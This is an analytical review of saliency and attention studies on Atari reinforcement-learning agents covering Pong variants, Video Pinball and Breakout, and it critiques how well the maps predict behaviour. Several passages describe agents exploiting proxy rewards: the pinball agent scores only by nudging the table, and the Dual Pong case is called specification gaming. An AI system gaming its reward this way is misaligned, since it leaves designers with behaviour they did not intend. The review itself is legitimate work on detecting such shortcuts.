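All the agents learned with A2C (advantage actor-critic), an algorithm that trains a policy alongside an estimate of future reward. Beylier and colleagues tracked the attention profiles of ten agents per version, summing the saliency over each labelled object. In every version, the agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and then to their own. Early in training, attention differed little between the two balls or between the two paddles, but these differences became clearer later.

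Performance improved late in this sequence. Beylier and colleagues (2024) show one agent from each version and report that the largest changes in each agent's profile came before its score rose markedly. Each agent began attending to its own paddle at about the time its score rose. The researchers marked the periods of improvement by hand, so the timing is approximate.

The first phase may not involve any learning. Object size affects even an untrained network's profile, so the early attention to the scores could come from their size on the display. Showing that training produced this attention would require comparing the profile with the profile at step zero.

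The late phase makes more sense as a stage of learning. To return a ball, the agent has to compare the ball's height with its own, and its own position helps little until the network can locate the ball. Beylier and colleagues also trained agents on games with altered speeds. When the ball moved faster but the paddles did not, agents attended substantially more to their own paddle, eventually more than to the opponent's, and training took about 4 million steps instead of 3 million. Size cannot explain this difference, because the objects were the same size at both speeds. A faster ball leaves less room for error in placing the paddle, which would make the paddle's position more important. The result comes from three agents per setting.

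Beylier and colleagues (2024) recorded which combinations of objects individual neurons in the last hidden layer responded to. They counted a neuron towards a combination if every object in it received more than a quarter of the relevance of that neuron's most relevant object, and all other objects received none. In the two-ball games, neurons at first responded to both balls together. As training went on, the neurons of the Distractor Pong agent increasingly responded to the main ball and not the other one.

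### The profiles after training

The return rose in all three versions. In Dual Pong, the return adds the rewards from both balls, so we can't tell from it whether an agent earned its reward by beating the opponent or by hitting the extra ball.

Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents per version and compared their profiles at the end of training. Agents from Baseline and Distractor Pong attended most to the main ball, while agents from Dual Pong attended most to the extra ball. Distractor Pong agents still gave some attention to the extra ball, although it earned them no reward. An ANOSIM test comparing Distractor and Dual Pong gave R = 0.97, which is close to complete separation and higher than any value the researchers found between algorithms on the Atari games. They left Baseline Pong out of this test because it has no extra ball.

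R can be high even when the differences are small, and the 2024 paper describes the Dual Pong agents as only slightly preferring the extra ball. It also reports that the combinations of objects their neurons attended to varied more from agent to agent than they did in the other versions. We would expect both findings if the two balls were worth nearly the same to a good player.

Gradient, SmoothGrad and blur maps also put more saliency on the main ball in Distractor Pong and on the extra ball in Dual Pong, although the gap was clearer with layer-wise relevance propagation. These three methods put much more saliency on the agent's score than layer-wise relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that these less sharp maps spread saliency from the agent's paddle to the score display when the paddle is near the top wall.

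They attribute the difference between the groups to the reward. But Distractor and Dual Pong also have different winning scores, and the extra ball bounces off the opponent's paddle in one game and passes through it in the other. The reward is the most likely cause, because it changes which ball is worth playing, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. One could do so by keeping the ball movement and winning score from Dual Pong and setting the extra ball's reward to zero.

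Evidence from a different task also suggests that the reward influences what an agent attends to. In several driving scenarios in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, the correlation between attention and risk was positive under one reward and negative under another.

### Making the agents choose

The behavioural test forces an agent to choose between two balls. Beylier and colleagues generated 100 pairs of ball paths with various starting positions and speeds. In each pair, both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment, farther apart than the length of the paddle, so the agent can hit only one. They then counted how often the agent hit each ball.

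In the later paper, Beylier and colleagues gave the test to 20 trained agents per version. The agents most often hit the ball that had received more attention, which was the main ball for Distractor Pong agents and the extra ball for Dual Pong agents. Distractor Pong agents still hit the extra ball in some trials, even though this meant missing the main ball.

The test confirms that the two versions differ in play as well as in profile. It is weaker evidence that an individual agent's profile predicts its choices. Plotted by relative attention and relative number of hits, the agents form one cluster for each version, but the same clusters would appear if the reward affected attention and choices separately, with no connection between them in individual agents. The evidence would be stronger if, among agents from the same version, those with more attention on the extra ball also hit it more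 often. The researchers report no such comparison.

An agent may also hit the extra ball without aiming for it. It may move towards the main ball too late and meet the extra ball on the way, or its paddle may already be in the extra ball's path. Running the same trials with only the extra ball would show whether Distractor Pong agents move towards it.

In Dual Pong, the agent is rewarded for playing the extra ball, so this is a shortcut only if the designer wanted the agent to win points against the opponent and added the extra-ball reward as a bonus or an aid to learning. In that case, Dual Pong is a small example of specification gaming. The designer could detect this without a saliency map by counting the points the agent wins with the main ball.

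### Why agents still attended to the unrewarded ball

Hitting the extra ball in Distractor Pong earns nothing, so the reward can't explain why the agents still attended to it somewhat. They may sometimes have confused the two balls.

On the researchers' screen the balls are easy to tell apart, one nearly white (236, 236, 236) and the other yellow (255, 255, 0). The agents never saw these colours, because the software converted each frame to greyscale first. The standard conversion is

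grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue,

which gives 236 for the white ball and 226 for the yellow one. The difference is 10 levels out of 255, or about 4%. A network can learn to use a difference that small, but the balls otherwise looked alike, and filters that respond to one would respond to the other almost as strongly. A Distractor Pong agent could also tell which ball mattered from the opponent's paddle, which stays level with the main ball.

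Another explanation is that the agent uses the extra ball to locate the main ball. The balls start each round moving in the same horizontal direction and opposite vertical directions, so until one of them meets a paddle, the main ball's position can be worked out from the extra ball's. If the extra ball is 15 pixels above the middle, the main ball is 15 pixels below the middle, at the same distance from the agent. Nothing in training discourages the network from using this redundant cue, so an agent could rely on the extra ball without ever trying to hit it.

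Both explanations could be partly right. If confusion is the cause, making one ball much darker should reduce both the attention to the extra ball and the number of stray hits. If the linked starts are the cause, starting each ball in its own random direction should reduce the attention. The stray hits in the forced-choice test fit confusion better, because an agent that used the extra ball only to locate the main one would move towards the main one. But many of the test's paths break the link between the balls, so an agent that had learned to locate the main ball this way could also move the paddle to the wrong place.

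Beylier and colleagues also swapped the colours of the two balls, trained 20 new agents per version and found the same pattern of attention. They conclude that the agents' choices reflected learned relevance and not low-level visual cues. Attention followed the rewarded ball whichever colour it had, which does rule out a fixed preference in the network for one of the two colours. However, the swap changed each ball's greyscale value by only about 10 levels, so it was a weak test even for a colour preference.

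The swap also doesn't show how a trained agent recognises the main ball, because the new agents could learn the new colours during training. The experiment compared the agents' profiles and did not repeat the forced choices. Swapping the colours after training would be more informative. If the agent then played the wrong ball, it must have been using brightness. If its choices stayed the same, it must have been using something else, such as the balls' movement or the opponent's paddle.

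### What the profile added to the forced-choice test

The profile added little to the main result. Anyone who knows that the game has two balls with different rewards would think to test which one the agent plays. The forced-choice test does this directly, and researchers could repeat it at every checkpoint to find out when the preference forms. The published tests used fully trained agents, so they don't show whether attention shifted to the extra ball before the agents began to favour it. If it did, the profile would have been useful as a warning.

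The profile was more useful for the score display, which nobody had expected to matter. In the 2024 paper, Beylier and colleagues noticed that Dual Pong agents paid more attention to the displayed scores than agents from the other versions did, even though the scores give no information about where either ball will go. They therefore repeated the forced-choice test with every combination of scores from 0 to 40 for the agent and 0 to 20 for the opponent. They tested each of 50 agents on all 861 combinations, using the same 100 pairs of paths each time.

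The displayed scores influenced which ball the agents hit, but the effect varied between agents. Some played mostly the main ball until their own score came close to 40, then tended to switch to the extra one. Others favoured the main ball while the opponent had fewer than 10 points and the extra ball after that. Since only the displayed scores changed between these trials, this is good evidence that the agents used them. The researchers rescaled each agent's results around its own average before grouping the agents, so a shift towards the extra ball in the grouped results doesn't necessarily mean that an agent hit it in most trials.

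The switch near 40 makes sense given the reward. If hits on the extra ball count towards the 41 points, as the higher target implies, an agent with 40 points can finish the game with one such hit and doesn't need to defend itself for the rest of the rally. The change at 10 is harder to explain as strategy, because the opponent still needs 11 points. A score display normally gains a second digit at 10, so the agents may have been reacting to the extra bright pixels. Testing the same agents with the digits replaced by a plain block of similar size and brightness would help to distinguish these explanations.

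## Video Pinball and Breakout: scoring by nudging the table and relying on the bricks

Beylier and colleagues wrote Dual Pong so that the extra ball would give reward. In Video Pinball, a 1980 Atari game, an agent found a source of points that no researcher had deliberately added. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examines this agent and several others that played Breakout. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

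### Pinball without the flippers

Under Atari's published rules for Video Pinball, the player aims for the highest score they can get and tries not to lose the ball. The player uses the joystick to control two flippers, which send the ball back up when it drops to the bottom of the screen. Holding down the red button while pushing the joystick "nudges" the ball in that direction instead. Too much nudging causes a tilt, after which the ball scores no more points and the player loses any extra balls.

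Lapuschkin and colleagues trained an agent that steered the ball entirely by nudging the table, balancing the nudges to avoid a tilt. It first moved the ball to a pipe at the top right and passed it through exactly four times. Each pass scores points, and the fourth earns an extra ball. The agent then moved the ball to a pipe at the top left and bounced it through indefinitely. Each pass there scores the same number of points and also raises the bonus the player receives when the ball is lost.

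The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to make relevance maps of the agent's play. At first the relevance was concentrated on the ball and the right-hand pipe, with some on a row of icons at the bottom of the screen that change with each pass. After the fourth pass, the icons lost their relevance and the left-hand pipe gained it. The flippers received almost none throughout the game.

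This strategy works because the game punishes nudging only above a threshold, and an agent can control the ball while staying below it. On a real pinball table, a few strong shoves would cause a tilt. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out that the agent might stop doing well if someone updated the game to prevent excessive nudging.

Whether this is a shortcut depends on what the designers wanted. Atari's rules allow nudging, and the agent keeps the ball in play and scores points, so it succeeded if the aim was a high score in this program. But if the designers wanted an agent that plays pinball with the flippers, or one that could play on a real table, the score was a proxy reward and the agent exploited it.

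Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that the maps make the strategy much easier to notice, because someone watching the game would need to see many rounds to realise that the agent ignores the flippers. But a log of the agent's actions would also show this, since flipper moves and nudges are different joystick commands. The maps also suggest that the flippers' position on the screen hardly affects the network's output, but the researchers report no intervention that tests this. One could paint over the flippers and check whether play stays the same, or lower the tilt threshold and measure how much of the score remains.

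Such tests were rare at the time. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence about game-playing agents, and only three of the claims had additional or more direct experimental evidence.

Someone also had to look at the maps to find the Pinball strategy. To reduce this work, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, which shrinks many relevance maps to a common size and groups similar ones for a person to review. It needs no object labels, so it could reveal a cue that an attention profile would leave out. The researchers applied it to both games, but its clearest success was finding that an image classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the pictures. They had missed this when they inspected the maps by eye. Changing the padding strongly affected the classifier's output.

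### Learning from stored experience

The Pinball and Breakout agents learned by DQN, short for deep Q-network. A DQN agent has no separate policy. Its network estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking that action, with later rewards counting for less. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. After each action, the training algorithm can compute a better estimate from what happened:

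target = r + γ × (highest Q-value in the next state),

where r is the reward just received and γ is the discount factor, for example 0.99. Suppose the network estimates 2.0 for moving left, the move earns 1 point, and the best Q-value in the next state is 1.5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 1.5 = 2.485, so training raises the estimate for moving left.

The agent stores each experience (the state, action, reward and next state) in a replay buffer, or replay memory. Each update uses a random batch from the buffer, so the network learns from a mixture of situations rather than a run of almost identical frames. When the buffer is full, new experiences replace the oldest.

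In Breakout, the Q-values of the four actions are usually close, because one move makes little difference while the ball is far from the paddle. Lapuschkin and colleagues tracked the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values as a fraction of the highest. After two epochs of training (an epoch is 100,000 updates), the gap fluctuated without a pattern. After 200 epochs, it stayed near zero except when a falling ball reached the height at which the agent had to act.

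Most of a Q-value in this game is therefore a forecast of points that hardly depends on the next action. So the bricks could have high relevance because they show how many points remain, even if they didn't affect where the agent moved the paddle.

### Ball, paddle and tunnel in Breakout

A Breakout player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Each brick the ball hits disappears and scores points. A good strategy is to clear a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball gets above the wall and bounces among the most valuable bricks without returning to the paddle.

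Lapuschkin and colleagues trained six agents for 200 epochs and saved a checkpoint after each one. They gave every checkpoint the same frames, taken from a game played by a fully trained agent, so even a beginner's network received pictures of tunnels. They measured relevance on the ball, the paddle and the tunnel, which they defined as the cleared pixels in the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks. For each object they calculated

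r = (relevance on object / relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object).

If an object fills 0.5% of the frame and receives 5% of the relevance, r is 10, which means its pixels receive ten times the average relevance. Unlike the attention profile of Beylier and colleagues, r accounts for the object's size.

The ball gained relevance first, before the agents could play even at a basic level, and the paddle followed a few epochs later. According to the researchers, this is because the ball's position and direction predict a coming gain or loss even for an agent that can't yet control the game, whereas the paddle matters only once the network has linked an action to a later reward. The agents in two-ball Pong also learned to attend to their own paddle late. The tunnel's relevance rose from about epoch 40 or 50, when the agents began trying to dig tunnels, and levelled off around epoch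 80.

Lapuschkin and colleagues interpret this last rise as the agents discovering a long-term strategy. The agents did dig tunnels, but it is less clear that relevance on the tunnel shows they were aiming for it. Gradient maps of the same agents show no saliency on the tunnel. The researchers consider these maps less informative because the maps also highlight empty areas around the ball.

The tunnel's relevance also depends on the w²-rule, which the researchers used in the first layer so that black areas, such as the gaps left by cleared bricks, could receive some relevance. That layer's filters cover 8 by 8 pixels, which is wider than one column of bricks at this resolution, so some of the tunnel's relevance could come from the bricks next to it or from a ball passing through.

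Atrey and colleagues tested the tunnel explanation on an agent trained with A2C. They shifted the wall, including the tunnel, sideways within a frame. If saliency on the tunnel meant that the agent was aiming at tunnels, it should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when they moved the wall left and strengthened when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not produce the expected pattern. They conclude that the saliency depended heavily on location. The result shows that high saliency on a tunnel is weak evidence that an agent is aiming at it, but it doesn't refute the 2019 explanation, because they tested a single agent trained with a different algorithm and measured saliency rather than where the agent sent the ball.

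The maps were more helpful with a fault that appeared late in the game. After losing a ball, the player has to press the fire button to launch the next one. With most of the bricks gone, the trained agent did this only if its paddle was near the centre. In one recorded case, relevance on the paddle peaked as the agent tried to reach the ball, then fell to almost nothing once the ball was gone. The paddle was already against the wall, so choosing to move right left the screen unchanged, and the agent kept making the same choice.

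This fault could easily go unnoticed in the score, because the agents took a random action 10% of the time. With four actions to choose from, the agent would press fire by chance about once in 40 decisions, or about every three seconds at four frames per decision. The agent therefore relied on random actions to finish a game, and a user would probably switch those off. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the fault to a lack of training data from nearly empty screens. The agent had often needed the fire button as a beginner, but rarely in the later stages of the game.

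### Changing the network and the memory

Lapuschkin and colleagues also trained agents with two other networks. Both comparison networks lack a layer that the standard one has, in different places:

| Network | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Relevance on ball and paddle | Relevance on tunnel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 3 | 2 | Rises early | Rises from about epoch 40 |
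| Shallower vision | 2 | 2 | Rises about 5 epochs later | Rises in two stages and ends higher |
| Small | 3 | 1 | Rises very early | Stays low |

They suggest that having fewer convolutional layers slows object recognition but still allows a strategy to develop later. However, the network with two convolutional layers also had fewer filters per layer and half as many hidden units, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

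They attribute the small network's result to its limited capacity for making decisions, but poor ball control could also explain it. This agent returned the ball only three times out of four, an average of three returns before a miss. Agents that lose the ball so quickly rarely clear a tunnel, so the network would have had few chances to learn what a tunnel is worth.

The researchers compared replay memories of 50,000, 1 million and 5 million experiences. With the largest memory, relevance on the tunnel began to rise later, rose more abruptly and ended higher than with the smallest. They suggest that a large memory delays the new strategy because its many clumsy early games take a long time to replace, and that a small memory holds too few examples of skilled late play to teach the strategy well.

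### Four algorithms and one wall of bricks

In 2025, Beylier and colleagues studied ten Breakout agents for each of four algorithms. DQN and QR-DQN learn Q-values and use a replay buffer. DQN estimates the average future reward for each action, while QR-DQN estimates the range of possible outcomes using 50 quantiles. A2C and PPO train a policy directly and learn only from recent play, and PPO also limits how far each update can change the policy. All four algorithms used the same network architecture up to the final layer.

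At first, attention changed in much the same way under all four algorithms. Attention to the bricks and the displayed score decreased, and attention to the ball and the paddle increased, before the agents' scores had noticeably improved. The bricks' share of attention to labelled objects then rose to about 60% in the DQN and QR-DQN agents but stayed at about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents. Bricks cover far more of the screen than the ball, which inflates their share, but this applies equally to all four algorithms.

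The final scores do not explain the split. QR-DQN reached about 400 points, the same as A2C and PPO, but its brick share was like DQN's. This is the best evidence that agents with similar scores can rely on different inputs. Attending to the bricks does not always go with weaker play, though it did for DQN, which levelled off at about 200 points. Its attention to the bricks began to rise early, at about the time its score stopped improving.

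To find out whether the difference mattered, the researchers changed the colour of the bricks and let the agents play without further training. They measured the effect as

Δr = (average score with new colours − average score without) / average score without,

averaging each score over ten games. A fall from 400 points to 8 would give −0.98, and no change would give 0. They tested every agent after each million training steps. For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1 during training, which is close to total failure. For A2C and PPO it stayed near 0.

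As a control, the researchers recoloured the score display and the wall above the bricks, which together cover a similar number of pixels. This had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms, so the size of the changed area alone can't explain the failure. In this case, the attention profile correctly indicated which agents would be vulnerable and which change would harm them. Neither could be inferred from the scores of QR-DQN, A2C and PPO.

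A match like this is not guaranteed. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score while an A2C agent played. Performance fell by different amounts depending on the alteration, but saliency on the score changed in nearly the same way each time. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was at most 0.274. Saliency correctly identified the score as an input the agent used, but it gave almost no indication of how much each alteration would lower performance.

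### Is relying on the bricks a shortcut?

An agent playing Breakout can legitimately rely on the bricks, because hitting them scores points and their layout determines how the ball will bounce and where a gap is worth aiming for. Changing the bricks' colour leaves the layout the same, so it should not affect how the agent plays. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) applies this standard to variations of many Atari games, including colour changes, on which a reliable agent should do at least as well as on the original.

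A relevance map can't show whether an agent uses the bricks' layout or depends on their colour, since both place relevance on the same pixels. The recolouring test can detect only the dependence on colour. It leaves every brick in place, so an agent that could recognise bricks regardless of colour would still have all the information it needs. The DQN and QR-DQN agents evidently could not do this. They depended on the bricks' brightness, since the software converts the screen to greyscale, as it did for two-ball Pong.

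These agents may have used the layout sensibly but detected it with filters that work only at the original brightness, so we can't conclude that they followed colour instead of layout. Testing this would require keeping the brightness the same, changing the arrangement of the bricks, and checking whether the agent sends the ball somewhere else. One could also train agents on bricks of random colours. If these agents still attended heavily to the bricks and played well after recolouring, their attention would reflect a useful reliance on layout.

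The near-zero scores suggest that recolouring the bricks made the agents often miss the ball, as well as spoiling their aim, because an agent that keeps returning the ball will hit bricks wherever it aims. The brightness of the bricks somehow affected how the agents moved the paddle.

The structure of Q-values may explain this. Suppose the Q-value is 5.00 for moving left and 4.90 for moving right, and the bricks contribute 3.00 to each as part of the forecast of future reward. If the new colours reduce that contribution by 10% for left and 5% for right, the values become 4.70 and 4.75, and the agent goes the wrong way. In a policy network, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so the output that selects actions doesn't have to include the forecast. A2C and PPO agents also predict future reward, but through a separate output that isn't used to choose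 actions after training.

This is a conjecture, and one of the 2019 results is some evidence against it. The gaps between Q-values were largest when the ball was near the paddle, which is when a wrong move matters most. Recolouring would have to shift the Q-values quite unevenly to change the agent's choice at those moments.

The agents meet half of the definition of a shortcut strategy, because they do the task only while a certain feature of training stays the same. But when that feature changes, they stop playing well, which Shah and colleagues would class as an ordinary failure, not goal misgeneralization.

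### How the buffer size changes brick attention

Beylier and colleagues suspected that the replay buffer caused the difference between the algorithms. They trained DQN and QR-DQN agents with buffers of 100, 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million experiences, with three agents for each size. Attention to the bricks was about 60% with the two larger buffers and about 25% at the low end of the range, where it was close to the level for A2C and PPO. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better with recoloured bricks, and the researchers report that this held when agents had similar scores.

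This is stronger evidence than the comparison between algorithms, because A2C and DQN differ in many ways, while these agents differed only in buffer size. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and the researchers conclude that something else also contributes to its sensitivity to the bricks. With only three agents per setting, the exact percentages are uncertain.

Their explanation is that a buffer lets the agent reuse past experiences many times, which can amplify rare but informative events such as particular arrangements of bricks. But a larger buffer does not, in the long run, increase the number of times each experience is used. The DQN agents trained on a batch of 32 after every 4 steps. In a full buffer of N experiences, each one stays for N steps and so for N/4 updates, and each update picks it with probability 32/N. The expected number of uses is

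(N/4) × (32/N) = 8,

whatever the size of the buffer. (Experiences from the start of training are an exception, because the agent draws on them more often while the buffer is filling up.)

The size of the buffer changes how varied the experiences in a batch are. A buffer of 100 experiences holds a short stretch of one game, during which the wall hardly changes, so the bricks are little help in predicting why one moment in the batch is worth more than another. A buffer of a million holds experiences from many games, with walls ranging from full to nearly empty. The state of the wall then helps predict how many points are still to come, so training would encourage the network to use it.

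Variety can't be the whole explanation, however. The A2C and PPO agents learned from 100 games running in parallel, so their updates could also include walls at many stages, but their attention to the bricks stayed low. High attention to the bricks may require both a varied set of walls and an output that predicts points. One could test this by training DQN with a small buffer filled from 100 parallel games. If brick attention rose to about 60%, variety would be the likely cause. If it stayed near 25%, the age of the stored experiences would be a better candidate, since a large buffer also keeps games from when the agent played differently.

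In the 2019 experiment, too, a larger memory led to more relevance on part of the wall, although Lapuschkin and colleagues measured relevance on the cleared columns and Beylier and colleagues measured it on the bricks themselves. Lapuschkin's group took the increase as a sign of better strategy in 2019, while Beylier's group took it as a sign of fragility in 2025. Both could be right about their own agents, since nobody recoloured the bricks for the 2019 agents or checked whether the 2025 agents with large buffers were better at digging tunnels.

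## Atari Pong: agents that follow the opponent's paddle

In Breakout, a saliency measure indicated that the DQN agents depended on the bricks, and a recolouring test confirmed it. The evidence is less consistent for Atari's original Pong, which has one ball and an opponent controlled by the game. Between 2018 and 2024, three groups of researchers made saliency maps of strong Pong agents and saw different things in them. One group then hid the opponent's paddle and found that its agents could no longer return the ball, which there had been no reason to expect from the maps.

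### A strong agent that seemed to ignore the ball

Greydanus and colleagues studied an agent trained with A3C, a form of advantage actor-critic in which many copies of the agent play in parallel. The agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often winning points with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, the researchers thought it first lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

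Their blur maps, however, showed that while the ball was approaching, nearly all the saliency was on the agent's own paddle and very little was on the ball. After the agent played its shot, the saliency was centred on the ball. The researchers reasoned that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent needed little information from each frame and could win by carrying out a precise series of actions. They took this as evidence that it had overfitted to one particular opponent, and thought that nobody could have discovered this from its play alone.

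Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) also found an agent that fits this description. In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, they made Grad-CAM maps of A3C agents at two stages of training. The score in Pong is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so it runs from −21 to 21. After 500,000 frames, the agent averaged 14.99 and followed the ball up and down, and its maps highlighted the ball. After at least 40 million frames, it won all 100 test games by 21 to 0. By then its play was visibly repetitive. It hit the ball only once in each rally, sent it on the same course nearly every time and withdrew to the lower right corner. Weitkamp and colleagues conclude that it was mostly not reacting to the ball.

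However, the two studies' results differ on how reliance changes with training. Greydanus and colleagues found that their Pong agents' saliency shifted slightly towards the ball as the agents improved.

The agent's memory may also explain the low saliency on the ball in the 2018 maps. The blur leaves this memory untouched, so the agent may have remembered the ball's course. The researchers measured the memory's importance by shrinking its contents by 1%. This changed the agent's output most just before the ball reached the paddle, when one would expect a remembered course to matter. They call the result preliminary because the agent might be most sensitive to any change at that moment.

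Moving the ball a few pixels in mid-flight would help decide between the two explanations. An agent carrying out a fixed series of actions would miss the ball, while one that used the ball's position would adjust. Greydanus and colleagues report no such test.

### Hint pixels: a case with a known answer

Greydanus and colleagues checked their maps against a known answer by training agents with hint pixels that gave away an expert agent's favoured action. These new agents used supervised learning to copy the expert's actions. Control agents learned in the same way, but their hint pixels had random values. After 3 million frames, all the agents played at or above the human baseline, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them. However, the two kinds of agents had clearly different maps in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders.

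The researchers then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of each kind, first without saliency maps and then with them. They asked which agent had the more robust strategy. Converted from percentages, the answers were:

| What the students saw | Can't tell | Agent trained with real hints | Control agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video only | 5 | 15 | 11 |
| Video with saliency map | 5 | 8 | 18 |

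With the maps, correct answers rose from 11 to 18, and 21 students named the hint pixels as the first agent's main source of information. However, 13 students still didn't pick the control agent. All the students had seen the plain videos first, so some of the gain could come from a second viewing.

The opponent's paddle in Pong is a harder case for a map than the hints were. The hints appeared away from the game on the screen and were of no use to a sound player, whereas the paddle is part of the game and a sound player would have some use for it.

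### Few of the readings had been tested

Atrey and colleagues included four claims about the 2018 Pong agent in their survey, and none was supported by an experiment. Most of the surveyed claims (87%) proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour rather than only describing where the saliency was. Three claims (7%) had further evidence, which came from watching more games in one case and from changing the game in the other two. In one of those two, researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions placed an extra pellet beside its usual path, and the agent went past without eating it.

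Atrey and colleagues recommend splitting each claim into three parts: the objects that are salient, what the agent has learned about them, and the behaviour that results. A researcher can then change the objects and check whether the rest of the claim still holds. They ran their own tests in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which researchers can set positions and scores directly. The game itself could produce the resulting frames, unlike frames with a blurred patch. They also warn against "fat-hand" interventions, which change other relevant things along with the intended one, such as teleporting the player to a new position.

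Besides the Breakout tunnel and the Amidar score display, the researchers tested a claim about the enemies in Amidar. Enemies near the player seemed to have more saliency, which could mean that the agent had learned to recognise and avoid them. In ordinary play, the blur maps weakly supported this, with correlations between distance and saliency of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies closer and farther away, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13 with no consistent direction, so distance probably wasn't causing the original pattern. The researchers didn't measure whether the agent still escaped, so the test helps interpret the maps but doesn't show how well the agent plays.

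They ran no experiment on Pong, so the 2018 explanation remained untested.

### Hiding the opponent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents with PPO for 20 million frames on Atari's Pong. The agents' average score was 16.4, compared with 14.6 for a human reference player and −20.7 for random play. Importance maps of PPO and DQN agents marked the ball and both paddles. The maps looked sound because a person would name the same objects as important in Pong.

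The researchers then made the opponent's paddle invisible. The opponent played as before, so returning the ball was no harder than in the normal game. Without further training, the agents fell to the level of random play, losing almost every point. The performance of DQN agents dropped similarly.

A memorised series of actions can't easily explain this, because these agents trained on a version of the game that ignores their choice 25% of the time and repeats their previous action. A fixed series would soon go wrong. PPO scored 20.9 in an older version, and part of that advantage may have come from a more predictable game, though the versions also differ in how many frames they skip per action. The agents in the newer version had to react to something on the screen, and the ball alone was not enough for them to play well when the opponent disappeared.

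### Why the opponent's paddle can replace the ball

The game moves the opponent's paddle down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the two heights was 0.996.

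We can estimate what this correlation means in pixels. When we predict one quantity from another with a straight line, the typical error is √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the quantity we are predicting. For r = 0.996, that factor is 0.089. If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156-pixel range the paper gives for play, its standard deviation is 156/√12, or 45 pixels, and the typical error is about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle extends 8 pixels either side of its centre, so an agent could return most balls by keeping its paddle level with the opponent's, without using the ball's position.

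The correlation must weaken when a strong agent plays, because the agent wins points with shots that the opponent can't reach. But it weakens while the ball is moving away from the agent, when a wrong estimate of the ball's height does little harm.

The opponent's paddle is also an easier cue than the ball. It is larger, and the ball flickers on the screen, which Delfosse and colleagues suggest makes the paddle more reliable. An agent is never penalized during training for following the paddle, because the opponent is always present and always follows the ball.

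### The same objects, used differently

An agent can have a good reason to track the opponent's paddle, such as aiming the ball away from it. Saliency on that paddle is therefore not a warning sign by itself, unlike saliency on the hint pixels.

Here is an invented agent that shows the difficulty. Let b be the height of the ball, e the height of the opponent's paddle and p the height of the agent's own paddle, all in pixels from the middle of the screen. The agent moves up when

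z = 0.9e + 0.1b − p

is positive and down when it is negative, so its paddle settles at 0.9e + 0.1b. All three heights affect z, and a saliency map could correctly mark all three objects. In the normal game e is close to b, so the paddle settles close to the ball.

Suppose we hide the opponent and the network responds as if e were 0. When the ball is 40 pixels above the middle, the agent's paddle settles only 4 pixels above it. The paddle is then 36 pixels too low and can reach only 8, so it misses the ball.

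A second agent could position its paddle using only the ball's height, and use the opponent's position only to choose which end of the paddle to hit the ball with. Its map could mark the same three objects, but the agent would still return the ball if the opponent were hidden, though it might aim less well. The maps mark the right objects for both agents but don't show how each agent uses them.

The size of each object's influence would be more informative. In the first agent, the opponent's height has nine times as much influence as the ball's. Delfosse and colleagues judged their maps by eye, and a numerical profile might have raised the suspicion earlier. But even an accurate profile wouldn't show whether the agent uses the opponent to find the ball or to aim.

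### Reading the dependence from a decision tree

The researchers discovered the problem through a different type of agent, which they call a Successive Concept Bottleneck agent, or SCoBot. A concept bottleneck is a stage at which all the information in a model has to pass through quantities that people can name. A SCoBot chooses an action in three stages:

1. An object detector lists the objects in the frame with their properties, such as position, previous position, size and colour. In these experiments, the researchers took this list from the console's memory.
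2. Fixed functions calculate relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about these quantities, selects the action.

The decision tree starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units, trained with PPO. A separate algorithm then converts the network into a tree, so a person can follow the questions that led to any action.

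In one Pong frame, the path through the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Delfosse and colleagues therefore examined how the opponent moves, and then hid the opponent. With the opponent hidden, the SCoBots also fell to the level of random play.

To fix this, they removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots, which played well whether or not the opponent was visible. In the normal game, the new SCoBots averaged 17.5, compared with 17.2 for those that had the opponent's position. This difference is well within the variation between runs, so agents don't need the opponent's position to score this well.

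In another remedy, the researchers kept the inputs the same but gave the agent extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. They report that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent. The extra reward also sped up the start of training. A beginner hit a winning shot about every 820 steps, compared with about every 2,200 without it.

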